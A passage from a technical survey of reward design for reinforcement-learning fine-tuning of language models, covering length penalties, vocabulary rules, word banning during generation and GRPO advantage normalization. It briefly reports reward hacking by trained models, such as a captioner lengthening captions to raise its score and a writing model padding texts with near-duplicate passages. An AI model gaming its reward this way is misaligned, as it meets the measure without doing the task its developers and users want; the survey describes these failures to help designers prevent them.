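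After masking, an unrelated change to the training algorithm raised accuracy from 36% to 38%, and adding the ramp then raised it to 41%. The gain from masking is the stronger result. The ramp's three-point gain equals about one problem on AIME 2024, which has only 30, although the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each. They also added their changes in a fixed order, and the ramp might have helped more or less at another point in the sequence.

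*Magistral* adopted the same ramp in June 2025 with a maximum penalty of 0.1, a tenth of DAPO's. A penalty's strength depends on its size relative to the reward for a correct answer. In DAPO, a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so the full penalty equals half of that difference. In Magistral, the difference is 0.9, and the full penalty equals a ninth of it. Magistral's penalty is therefore about a fifth as strong as DAPO's in relative terms.

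The ramp is still in use in 2026. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a model at JPMorganChase to turn questions into database queries, with a length penalty that ramps up from 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. According to their list of reward components, the penalty subtracts at most 0.1 from a possible total of 3.8, of which 2.0 is for a query that returns the right result. (The ramp's formula has a maximum of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, so the most it could subtract would be 0.05.) ACE-SQL (2026) also uses a ramp for its length penalty. GR3, the method of Li and colleagues, and the shopping model, all from 2026, use lengths that vary with the prompt.

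A ramp need not level off. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, trained a small model to describe sounds and found in early experiments that it mostly hacked the reward by writing longer captions. They subtracted

α × (1 − L_e / L_c) × (L_c − L_e)

from the score of any caption whose length L_c exceeded the expected length L_e. Both the relative and the absolute excess enter the formula, so the penalty starts gently and then steepens. With L_e at 13 and α at 0.4, the values for one of their datasets, a caption of length 14 loses 0.03, one of length 17 loses 0.38 and one of length 20 loses 0.98. Their reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1. A caption seven units too long therefore can't win on quality, and what began as a soft penalty has become a hard rule in practice.

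### Texts that are too short

If a score penalizes only long texts, the shortest text is the safest. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced an automatic score that compares a machine translation with one or more human translations. Its main component is precision, the share of the machine translation's word sequences that also occur in the human versions. Precision alone would also favor short texts, because a translation could score well by including a few safe words and leaving out the rest.

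BLEU multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, which Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, calls a "cheating detector". The standard penalty is 1 for a translation at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) for a shorter one, where r is the reference length and c is the translation length. A translation 10% shorter than the reference keeps about 89% of its score, and one half as long keeps about 37%. Excess length needs no separate penalty because extra words seldom match the reference and so lower precision.

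Most generated text has no reference translation to set its length. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model to write texts of up to several thousand words and used a target band instead. Another language model, QwQ-32B, reads the request and estimates a suitable range. If the request names a number of words, the range is 10% on either side of it. The length score is

- length / lower bound, for a text below the band
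- 1, for a text inside the band
- (maximum − length) / (maximum − upper bound), for a text above the band

For a 3,000-word essay, the band runs from 2,700 to 3,300 words, and an essay of 1,350 words scores 0.5. If the maximum is 12,000 words, for example, the score falls more slowly above the band than below it, and reaches 0.5 only at 7,650 words. Someone who asked for 3,000 words might well prefer the 1,350-word essay to the 7,650-word one, but the purpose here was to train a model that would otherwise write too little.

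The rule for turning requests into bands also changes the meaning of some requests. The instructions to QwQ-32B turn "no more than 2,000 words" into a band of 1,800 to 2,000 words. A 500-word text obeys that request, but its length score is 0.28. A model trained on this score will learn to treat an upper limit as a target.

Wu and colleagues combined the length score with a reward model for writing quality and a score for format and repetition. They computed an advantage within the group for each of the three scores, then averaged the advantages. They also retrained the model without some of its components, but never without the length score, so these tests don't show how much it contributed. The tests do show that a length score isn't enough by itself. Three versions trained with the same length score were rated from 1 to 10 on WritingBench for meeting length requirements. The full model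 got 8.5, the version without additional pretraining on books and reports got 7.4, and the version without either that pretraining or a planning stage got 7.0. The model also learned to reach the required length with near-duplicate passages.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) has no band at all. This study of summaries scores length as

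exp(−|target − length| / target)

so that the score falls as soon as a summary misses the target in either direction. With a target of 100 tokens, summaries of 50 and 150 tokens both score 0.61. The curve never reaches zero, and an empty summary still gets 0.37, the same as one of 200 tokens. This is another reason to combine a length score with a measure of content.

### A length that the user requests

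In the designs above, the developer or a second model chooses the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose it. They added an instruction to each mathematics problem to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and scored the response as

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

If the request is for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of either 500 or 1,500 tokens scores 0.85, while a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. A correct answer has to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to score below 0, so it nearly always outscores a wrong one. But because the penalty applies equally to short and long answers, a model that solves the problem in 300 tokens loses 0.21 unless it keeps writing.

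Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version that treats the requested length as a maximum. It multiplies correctness by a length factor:

α × (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1

With α again at 0.0003, a correct answer that uses exactly its budget scores 0.5. One that is 1,000 tokens under budget scores 0.8, and one that is 1,000 over scores 0.2. The constant 0.5 keeps a correct answer from scoring zero because of a small overrun. The score declines gradually instead of dropping at a hard cutoff because training relies on differences between scores.

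On mathematics, the first version kept its average answer length within about 3% of the requested length. This figure somewhat understates how far individual answers missed the target, because answers that are too long and answers that are too short can cancel out in the average. On subjects outside the training data, the error was 20–40%. Accuracy was about 1% lower than that of the same base model trained without a length target, and the second version closed this gap.

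With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions' accuracy was 20–25 percentage points higher than that of s1, an earlier method that forces the model to stop or continue at a set length. One reason is that L1 learns to fit its reasoning to the budget, whereas a forced stop often interrupts the reasoning. Words that indicate self-checking were about half as frequent in responses with a 512-token budget as in those with a 4,096-token budget.

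Models find it harder to learn to follow length requests when the requested lengths span a wide range. When Liu and colleagues trained with the second version's reward, the scores rose steadily with a window of 4,096 tokens but fluctuated with one of 16,384. They attribute the fluctuation to the requested lengths being spread too thinly for the model to learn each one. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver trained a model with just five length budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, so that it would learn faster. This restriction may also avoid the instability that Liu and colleagues saw. Naver used the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then the maximum-length reward for about 100.

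### Length relative to other answers

A fixed limit is too tight for some questions and too loose for others. An alternative is to compare each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, placed each answer on a scale between the shortest and the longest in its group. In Liu and colleagues' notation, a correct answer of length L receives

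0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

on top of its correctness reward. A wrong answer receives the same amount if it is negative and 0 otherwise. With lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the bonus for correct answers is 0.5, 0 and −0.5, while wrong answers get 0, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer can therefore never earn a bonus for being short.

The formula uses the distances between lengths rather than their rank order, so the penalty for the same number of extra tokens can be tiny or large. If the answers are 1,000, 1,020 and 9,000 tokens long, the 1,020-token answer loses only 0.0025 relative to the shortest. If they are 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens long, it loses a full point.

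Like ungated addition, the formula also favors shorter answers when every answer is wrong. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice with the same settings, once with a length reward for correct answers only and once with it for all answers. Rewarding only correct answers gave higher accuracy and also shorter output, even though the other run put pressure on more answers. The researchers' explanation is that rewarding all answers made short wrong answers and long correct ones similarly attractive, which weakened the incentive to shorten the correct ones. They tested their own length reward, not Kimi's, but the finding fits Li and colleagues' report that training with Kimi's formula collapsed.

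Arora and Zanette's penalty has the gate that Kimi's lacks. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the score of a correct answer as

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same prompt, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scores 0. Suppose there are two correct answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 110. They lie one standard deviation below and above their mean, so with α at 0.2 they lose 0.05 and 0.15. Two answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens lose exactly the same amounts, which is how Li and colleagues explain the penalty's damage to accuracy on easy questions.

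Liu and colleagues saw the total reward rise during training while accuracy at first fell. *Think Right* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which simply favoring shorter answers drastically reduced both length and accuracy. The researchers instead gave correct answers beyond the median length a smoothly declining bonus. They calculated the median over the last ten training steps on questions of similar difficulty, to make it less dependent on a single group.

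Another remedy is to penalize length more on questions the model already answers reliably, so that it can still write long answers to the others. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* multiplies its length term by a factor that grows with the number of correct answers in the group. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), warns that length penalties often make accuracy collapse suddenly and early in training. It describes GRPO-λ, which applies the penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers.

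### What the program counts

A scorer can measure length in tokens, words, characters or sentences, and each unit creates a different incentive. A character limit favors short words. A token limit favors common words, because a rare word usually counts as several tokens. A word limit does neither, so it suits the notice for language learners only if another rule keeps the words simple. Tokens are the natural unit for measuring the cost of computation.

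In a pilot experiment for the study of summaries, a penalty on length in tokens kept summaries much closer to the desired length than a penalty on length in sentences. In early trials, some summaries had reached five times the target. A likely reason is that limiting the number of sentences doesn't limit how long each sentence can be.

Setting length targets in words and caps in tokens can create conflicts. Wu and colleagues allowed target bands of up to 12,000 words but capped output at 14,000 tokens. English text usually needs about 1.3 tokens per word, so a 12,000-word text would take around 15,600 tokens and exceed the cap even if the model used no tokens for planning.

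For reasoning models, the designer must also decide whether the limit covers the reasoning, the answer or both. DAPO counts the whole response. Under such a limit, a model can make room for a longer answer by reasoning less. Aggarwal and Welleck found no sign of this in L1, where the ratio of reasoning to final solution stayed fairly stable across lengths. However, their problems had short answers that a verifier could check.

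Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, did run into it. The Tencent researchers trained a model on mathematics and science questions along with open-ended requests, for which a reward model rated the answer from −5 to 5. On the open-ended requests, the answers grew longer and longer while the reasoning stayed about the same length. They introduced two penalties for these requests and left the verifiable questions without any:

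- **Answer compared with reasoning:** a ramp like DAPO's applies to the number of tokens by which the answer exceeds the reasoning. It starts at 512 and reaches −1 at 2,048.
- **Answer alone:** there is no penalty up to 1,024 tokens. From there to 4,096, it is 0.00025 times the answer's full length, and beyond that it is 1.

The system doubles the sum of the two before adding it to the rating. Take an answer of 3,000 tokens that follows 1,720 tokens of reasoning. The answer is 1,280 tokens longer than the reasoning, which is halfway up the ramp and costs 0.5. Its own length costs 0.75, so the total deduction is 2.5 points. If the model adds 768 tokens of reasoning, the first penalty disappears and the deduction falls to 1.5. Nothing in the formula depends on whether those 768 tokens are useful. (The second penalty also begins with a jump, from 0 to about 0.26 at 1,024 tokens, because it applies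 to the full length and not to the excess.)

The researchers plotted the lengths of the reasoning and the answers, in characters, for training with and without these penalties. With the penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without them. The comparison doesn't include accuracy or answer quality, so it shows that the penalties changed the lengths as intended but not that the longer reasoning helped.

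Another of their experiments shows how much the penalties' effect depended on the types of requests used in training. When they trained only on open-ended requests, with the penalties still in place, both reasoning and answers began to lengthen abnormally after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at around 150. When the training also included mathematics and science questions, length grew gradually.

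## Banned words, required words and vocabulary levels

A program can count the words in a notice with little risk of error. Checking them against a vocabulary list is harder, because the program must decide whether "children" counts as "child" and whether a place name counts at all, so vocabulary checkers are often wrong about whether a text complies.

### Forms of vocabulary rule

When a list of banned words is a hard rule, a single listed word gives the text the rejection score. This is too harsh for words that are only a problem when repeated, such as "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that goblins appeared more and more often in models' metaphors.

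Lowering the score for each use suits such words better. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of training models to write detailed image captions, does this for hedging phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", because a model can avoid errors by making no definite claims. A caption can use a certain number of these phrases without penalty, depending on its length. Each further phrase multiplies the score by the same factor below 1. If that factor were 0.9, for example, two extra phrases would leave 81% of the score and ten would leave 35%.

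If a word is required, a text fails when the word is missing. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a 2024 survey of methods for generating text, describes requirements written as logical formulas. For example, a text might need either "food" or "foods" and either "table" or "tables". The survey also notes that forcing a model to write a word is harder than stopping it from writing one, and often requires searching through many possible texts.

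A list of permitted words is usually too strict as a hard rule, since most texts contain a word that isn't on the list. A softer version scores the share of words that are on the list. Draft A of the notice has one unlisted word in 58, and Draft E has nine in 120. With a penalty of 0.05 per unlisted word, Draft E loses nine times as much as Draft A, but its share of unlisted words is only about four times as large (7.5% compared with 1.7%). A model scored on the share can therefore offset an unlisted word by adding listed ones.

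Finally, a program can block unwanted words while the model is writing, instead of scoring the finished text.

### How a program checks the words

A typical check has four steps:

1. Split the text into words.
2. Reduce each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "went" becomes "go".
3. Set aside names and function words such as "the" and "of".
4. Look up the remaining words.

A phrase such as "put up with" consists of three easy words, but a beginner may not know what it means. *Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) describes a system that simplifies texts for language learners. In English, the system looks for listed phrases, longest first, before it looks up single words. Chinese has no spaces between words, and many words are compounds. If a compound isn't on the list, the system looks up its characters separately, so a difficult compound of two easy characters can pass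 as easy.

**Reducing to dictionary forms.** A program that matches only the exact form of a banned word misses its other forms. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) tested ways to keep banned words out of translations. The translations obeyed 91% of the bans when only exact forms were counted, but in one example with eight banned words, four appeared in another inflection and a fifth in another spelling. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, counts a banned word as a violation in lower case, in upper case or with an initial capital. A ban on "Paris" therefore doesn't cover "Parisian", which a designer may or may not want.

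Reducing words to lemmas can merge meanings that a learner would keep apart. When a lemma appears at several levels, Jeong and colleagues give it the lowest one. A rare meaning of a common word, such as "bank" said of a turning plane, can then pass as beginner's vocabulary.

A vocabulary check that leaves out names relies on a tagging program to identify them. If the program mistakes an ordinary word for a name, that word goes unchecked, and if it misses a name, the name may count as a hard word. Leaving out function words also changes the percentage of words counted as known. Jeong and colleagues cite research showing that learners need to know 95–98% of the words in a text to read it fluently. If half the words in a 100-word text are function words and five of the others are unknown, the reader knows 95% of all words but only 90% of the content words.

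None of these steps distinguishes using a word from quoting it. A notice might tell learners to leave the building when a sign shows the word "EVACUATE". The learners need to see that word, but the program counts it against the text.

Jeong and colleagues treat any word missing from their lists as too hard. At the highest level every listed word is allowed, so a word can fail only if it is missing from the list or an earlier step made a mistake. At that level, the original Wikipedia passages scored 81.9% in English, 71.6% in Japanese, 68.9% in Korean and 67.0% in Chinese, which means that between 18% and 33% of the content words failed.

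### Training on the share of easy words

Jeong and colleagues call their system Re-RIGHT. They used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite passages from Wikipedia for a chosen level of learner. A single model handles English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, with 43,786 words graded by official or widely used standards. For each passage the model wrote eight versions, and a program scored each one as

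2 × coverage reward + meaning reward + coherence reward

Coverage is the fraction of content words at or below the target level, with repeated words counted each time. The coverage reward is the rewrite's coverage minus the original passage's coverage. The subtraction doesn't affect the GRPO advantage, because all eight rewrites share the same original.

To compute the meaning reward, the program pairs each original sentence with the one to four sentences of the rewrite that resemble it most. A small model then judges whether each side of the pair follows from the other. The pair scores 1 if both do, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does, and the reward is the average over all pairs. A rewrite can therefore split a long sentence into several short ones without lowering its reward. However, this graded score also contains a hard rule: a rewrite with fewer sentences than the original gets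 no meaning reward, even if it only merges two short sentences and keeps their meaning.

For the coherence reward, a larger judging model rates from 0 to 100 how natural the rewrite sounds next to the original. With s as that rating divided by 100, the reward is

max(1 − ((1 − s) / 0.4)², 0) − 0.05 × J

J measures the overlap between the too-difficult words in the rewrite and those in the original, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. The deduction based on J discourages copying. Without it, ratings of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 give scores of 1, 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.

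Jeong and colleagues chose this quadratic curve because a linear penalty consistently led the model to write less natural text. This was probably because the model could too easily offset awkwardness with better coverage. If the rating itself were the reward, a drop from 80 to 70 would lower the score by 0.10. Coverage counts double, so five more points of it would make up the loss. On the quadratic curve, the same drop lowers the score by 0.31, and the model would need almost 16 more points of coverage. The curve is gentler at the top, where a drop from 100 to 90 lowers the score by only 0.06, which leaves room for the slight loss of polish that simplification tends to bring. Jeong and colleagues give no scores for the linear version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

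They compared Re-RIGHT with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were given the same passages and instructed to use only words at or below the target level. Each cell gives scores from 0 to 100 for coverage, meaning and coherence, averaged over all levels.

| Language | Coverage of original | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Re-RIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.3 | 71.0 / 76.1 / 84.6 | 77.7 / 72.0 / 82.8 | 81.6 / 80.8 / 82.9 |
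| Japanese | 46.6 | 58.8 / 59.7 / 84.7 | 65.8 / 61.7 / 85.2 | 71.9 / 78.0 / 81.4 |
| Korean | 48.8 | 56.3 / 65.6 / 88.5 | 62.4 / 69.3 / 87.0 | 70.4 / 87.1 / 84.4 |
| Chinese | 44.8 | 50.3 / 57.7 / 88.4 | 64.4 / 66.7 / 85.3 | 80.2 / 76.6 / 83.7 |

(The paper's main table has 76.0 for Japanese coverage, which is the average of the four languages. The figures here come from its breakdown by level.)

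The small trained model has the best coverage and meaning in every language, but is modestly less coherent. Its lead in English is less secure than the table suggests, because Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, averaged about 79.6% coverage there with the same instruction and without any training. In the other three languages, no untrained model came close to Re-RIGHT. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, which probably hurt them on a task that requires checking each word.

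Level A1, the lowest, remained difficult. Coverage was 20.2% for the original passages, 45.1% for GPT-5.2 and 57.7% for Re-RIGHT, so more than four in ten content words in Re-RIGHT's output were above A1 or missing from the list. A hard rule against unlisted words would have rejected nearly every draft and left the model with little to learn from, as happened with overlong answers in *DLER*.

On news articles, which were not used in training, average coverage held up at 77.5%, but the meaning score was about 70, compared with 80.6 on Wikipedia. Some outputs were poor in ways that a word list can't detect. An A1 version of an astronaut's biography called the Challenger disaster the "Challenger problem". For one Korean passage, the model wrote the same sentence for the lowest and highest levels. Jeong and colleagues relied on automatic scores and did not test the texts on learners.

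They also retrained the model with parts of the score removed:

| Version | Coverage | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| Full score | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Each original sentence paired with only one | 74.0 | 73.3 | 83.7 |
| No meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| No coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the meaning reward, coverage rose by 8 points and meaning fell by 27.9. The text was as fluent as before but no longer kept the meaning of the original. Without the coherence reward, coverage was the highest of all, but coherence fell to 54.6, within the 30 to 59 range that the judge's instructions reserve for text that sounds clearly machine-generated. Ranking by coverage alone would have put this version first. The experiment is strong evidence that a vocabulary score needs other measures beside it, each of which guards against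 a different fault.

### Blocking words during generation

The simplest way to ban a word is to set its probability to zero at every step. However, models write in tokens, and one word may take several. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

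Longer lists of banned words do more damage to the writing. Paech and colleagues wanted to suppress "slop", the words and phrases that models overuse. The name Elara, for example, appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human writing. When they banned the tokens of 8,000 such patterns, a judging model's rating of the writing fell from 68 out of 100 to 28, and the stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

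Their alternative, the Antislop Sampler, waits until the whole pattern has appeared. It then goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. It matches whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation". The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban. At 0 the word is free, at 0.2 its probability falls to a hundredth, and at 1 the ban is absolute for practical purposes. A second filter then removes every candidate with less than a set fraction of the top candidate's probability. If the model draws the banned word again anyway, the sampler lets it stand.

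In their worked example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banned list. The ban has a strength of 0.2, which divides the word's probability by 100, and a filter removes any word with less than 10% of the top word's probability. After "The art of", "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" has only about 5% of that, so the filter removes it and the model still writes "Tapestry". In a story about something else, with plenty of likely alternatives, the same ban would usually lead the model to choose another word.

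The outcome depends heavily on the strength. At 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and the model would pick "Mural" about five times in six. A strength of 0.4 lowers a word's odds as much as a deduction of about 9.2β in the KL formula lowers a text's odds.

In Paech and colleagues' tests of the soft ban, a strength of 0.4 suppressed 90% of the banned patterns in ordinary story writing. When the prompt asked for a story using a banned phrase exactly three times, the sampler let the phrase through. A hard ban suppressed every pattern in ordinary writing and left the rating slightly above that of the unrestricted model. The main drawback is that going back so often cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

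To avoid that drawback, they also trained the model itself to suppress the banned patterns. At each point where a banned pattern began, the training lowered the probability of its first token and raised those of several alternatives. This adjustment stopped once an alternative led by a set margin. The training removed 83–92% of the patterns, depending on the length of the list, and left the writing about as good as before. In a separate test with the margin effectively switched off, suppression rose from 84.5% to 98.2%, but the rating fell from 67.9 to 19.6 and the output degraded into repetitions of single words. In the Re-RIGHT experiment, too, the version that best followed the vocabulary rule was the worst to read.

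*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking banned words with simply telling the model not to use them. The models played Taboo in Italian, where they had to describe a word without using five related words or any word that shared their roots. A description also failed if it contained the answer, although the instruction didn't mention this.

With the instruction alone, 91.2% of descriptions by Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules. Blocking tokens in advance raised this to 98.5%, and backtracking after each complete offending word raised it to 96.4%. Blocking in advance was stricter than necessary because it forbade any token that begins a banned stem. In English, for example, a ban on "carbon" would also block "car".

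The result was different for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it reached 97.4% from the instruction alone, compared with 92.3% and 87.1% under the two kinds of blocking. Most failures under blocking were descriptions that gave away the answer, the one word the program didn't block. With reasoning off, the model reached only 72.2% from the instruction alone. A reasoning model may therefore need less blocking, though this one still used some related forms of the banned words.

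Blocking didn't make the descriptions less useful in this test. Gemma acted as the guesser, and the researchers checked whether the start of the answer was among its ten most likely first tokens. This was true for 17.0% of Gemma's own descriptions when the program went back over offending words, and for 11.3% under the instruction. Both rates are low, so this is weak evidence about how well people would understand the descriptions.

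### Masking compared with rewriting

In *SRS-Stories*, Kamzela, Lango and Dušek (2025) generated stories for language learners. Apart from ten new words, each used at least three times, a story could contain only words the learner already knew. Their baseline was constrained beam search, which looks for likely texts containing the required words, with a mask that sets the probability of unwanted words to zero. In their own method, the model writes a story freely, a program lists the unknown words, and the model rewrites the story without them. The listing and rewriting steps repeat five times.

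The table shows unknown words and a judging model's ratings for lower-intermediate English, then human readers' ratings of 50 English stories per method. All ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Masking and search | Checking and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown words | 6.71% | 0.64% |
| Grammar, judging model | 3.22 | 4.05 |
| Coherence, judging model | 3.82 | 4.22 |
| Grammar, readers | 3.56 | 4.08 |
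| Coherence, readers | 3.96 | 3.92 |
| Use of the new words, readers | 1.24 | 3.88 |
| Overall, readers | 3.24 | 3.08 |

Masking left ten times as many unknown words in the stories as the other method did. Much of the gap is probably because a mask can block only listed words, and no list can include every word a learner doesn't know. Readers agreed with the judging model about grammar but not about coherence, and they found neither method clearly better overall. The methods differed greatly in how well the stories showed what the new words mean, which matters most for a learner.

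The two rules can also conflict. When the model rewrote stories in Chinese, only 1.7% of characters were unknown, but just 19% of the words to be taught appeared. When it listed synonyms before rewriting, 80% of the words to be taught appeared, but unknown characters rose to 7.3%. A score based only on unknown vocabulary would give a better result to the first set of stories, which left out most of the words to be taught. Even in English, each new word appeared about twice on average, short of the required three times.

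### Keeping to one language

Some vocabulary rules don't need a word list. In early training runs for *Magistral*, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response, so the developers added a bonus of 0.1 for using a single language. A program removes formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and a classifier identifies the language of each. The response gets the bonus if all three match. Because the classifier labels whole passages, a response is unlikely to lose the bonus over a foreign name or a quoted word, but occasional mixing can also go unnoticed.

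The developers also translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and instructed the model to write in the user's language. After training, the model rarely switched languages, even in languages outside those seven. The developers introduced the bonus and these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

On the AIME 2024 problems, the model scored 73.6% in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% in the six other languages. The developers suggest that having to reason in the language of the problem may have lowered accuracy somewhat. But the model they started from had a similar gap, so the bonus is probably not the main cause.

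## What group-relative training does to a combined score

GRPO trains a model on advantages, which it computes by taking each response's score, subtracting the mean score of all the responses sampled for the same prompt, and dividing by their standard deviation. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the other responses in the group, and a designer's weights can have quite different effects in training from the ones intended.

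### Small penalties become large

Suppose four texts score 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.9975 and their standard deviation is 0.0043, so each of the first three gets an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 produce the same advantages. When the other texts tie, losing a hundredth of a point therefore counts as much as failing completely. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calls this low-variance amplification. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant would have to be 0.0043 to halve the advantages in the first example.

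Drafts A and C of the notice score 0.57 and 0.55, a difference a designer would hardly care about. If they were the whole group, A would get an advantage of +1 and C would get −1. Multiplying the penalties by 1.12 would put C ahead by less than 0.002, and the two advantages would swap.

With pass-or-fail scores, the enlargement has a limit. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the advantages in terms of p, the share of texts that pass:

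- a passing text gets √((1 − p) / p)
- a failing text gets −√(p / (1 − p))

Prompts with a lone failure don't dominate training, even though the failing text gets a large negative score. If 15 of 16 texts pass, the failure gets a normalized score of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the whole update for a prompt is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is 0.24 when one text in 16 fails and 0.5 when the group splits evenly.

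Finely graded scores lack this safeguard. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines models that recommend lists of items, scored by the share of people who named each item. If only one list in a group contains a named item, and only one person in 40 named it, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had. One training run with such scores diverged after about 850 steps, when the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, went normally, so the researchers regard this enlargement of small differences as a worst case, not the typical outcome.

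An obvious remedy is to leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters trained this way scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs on school mathematics problems, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The training rewarded only correctness, where the division matters least, so the result is little evidence of how the change would work with graded penalties.

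### The six drafts as a training group

The table shows each draft's advantage when the six drafts form one group. The first three columns of numbers use the 60-word rule and subtraction, with different rejection scores. The last column uses the rule and multiplication.

| Draft | Rejection score 0 | Rejection score −1 | Rejection score −3.3 | Multiplication, rejection score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
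| A (58 words, one unlisted) | +1.40 | +1.12 | +0.88 | +1.49 |
| C (45 words) | +1.33 | +1.09 | +0.87 | +1.31 |
| D (5 words) | −0.28 | +0.39 | +0.60 | −0.46 |
| F (60 words, senseless) | −1.17 | +0.01 | +0.45 | −0.68 |
| B (61 words) | −0.64 | −1.30 | −1.40 | −0.83 |
| E (120 words, nine unlisted) | −0.64 | −1.30 | −1.40 | −0.83 |

In every column, training pushes down Draft B, which is one word over the limit, exactly as hard as Draft E, which is twice the limit.

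Lowering the rejection score correctly puts Draft F above the rejected drafts, but it also lowers the group's mean so far that training starts to reinforce F, a senseless five-word draft. At a rejection score of −3.3, which is low enough for the uncapped penalty, training reinforces F about half as strongly as the best draft. The gap between Drafts A and D also shrinks, from 1.68 to 0.28.

A rejection score should therefore be only slightly below the lowest score a passing text can get, and that lowest score shouldn't be far below other passing scores. This favors capping the penalty or multiplying. In this group, only multiplication reinforces just the two usable notices and also ranks the rejected drafts last.

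### Groups with no signal

When every draft in a group is rejected, all the advantages are zero. If each draft obeys a rule with probability q, all G drafts break it with probability (1 − q)^G. With eight drafts per prompt, a model that obeys the rule 5% of the time therefore learns nothing from 66% of its groups, and with sixteen the share falls to 44%.

Silent groups are common in practice. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a run with 16 answers per question in which every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early on and about 35% at the end. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups were all correct or all wrong at the worst point in training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct answer and the model's relative performance. A weaker model fails more problems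 anyway, so this doesn't show that silent groups caused the poor performance. The share is easy to compute, and Verma recommends recording it from the first step because other measures can look fine after learning has stopped.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues try to prevent silent groups by sampling each text at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They also add a second advantage that doesn't depend on the group:

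2√C × (r − 0.5)

Here C is the number of constraints in the prompt and r is the share that the text meets. With four constraints, a text that meets all of them gets +2 and one that meets none gets −2, even if every text in the group scores the same. But if every text meets three of the four, each gets +1, so training reinforces them all even though each breaks a rule. The researchers report that their method raised strict compliance by up to 5.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model.

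### Different mixtures, same advantage

GRPO adds up the rewards before it normalizes them, so two texts with the same total get the same advantage, whichever rewards make up that total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves this for any number of rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify a further loss. (This Nvidia team is not the one behind LASER.) In their example, the model writes two texts and each can earn two pass-or-fail rewards. If one text earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −1 and +1. If the other text earns both rewards, they are still −1 and +1. (The paper has −0.71 and +0.71 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

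The GDPO method normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The text that earns one reward now gets +1 and the text that earns both gets +2. A final step rescales all the advantages in the training batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

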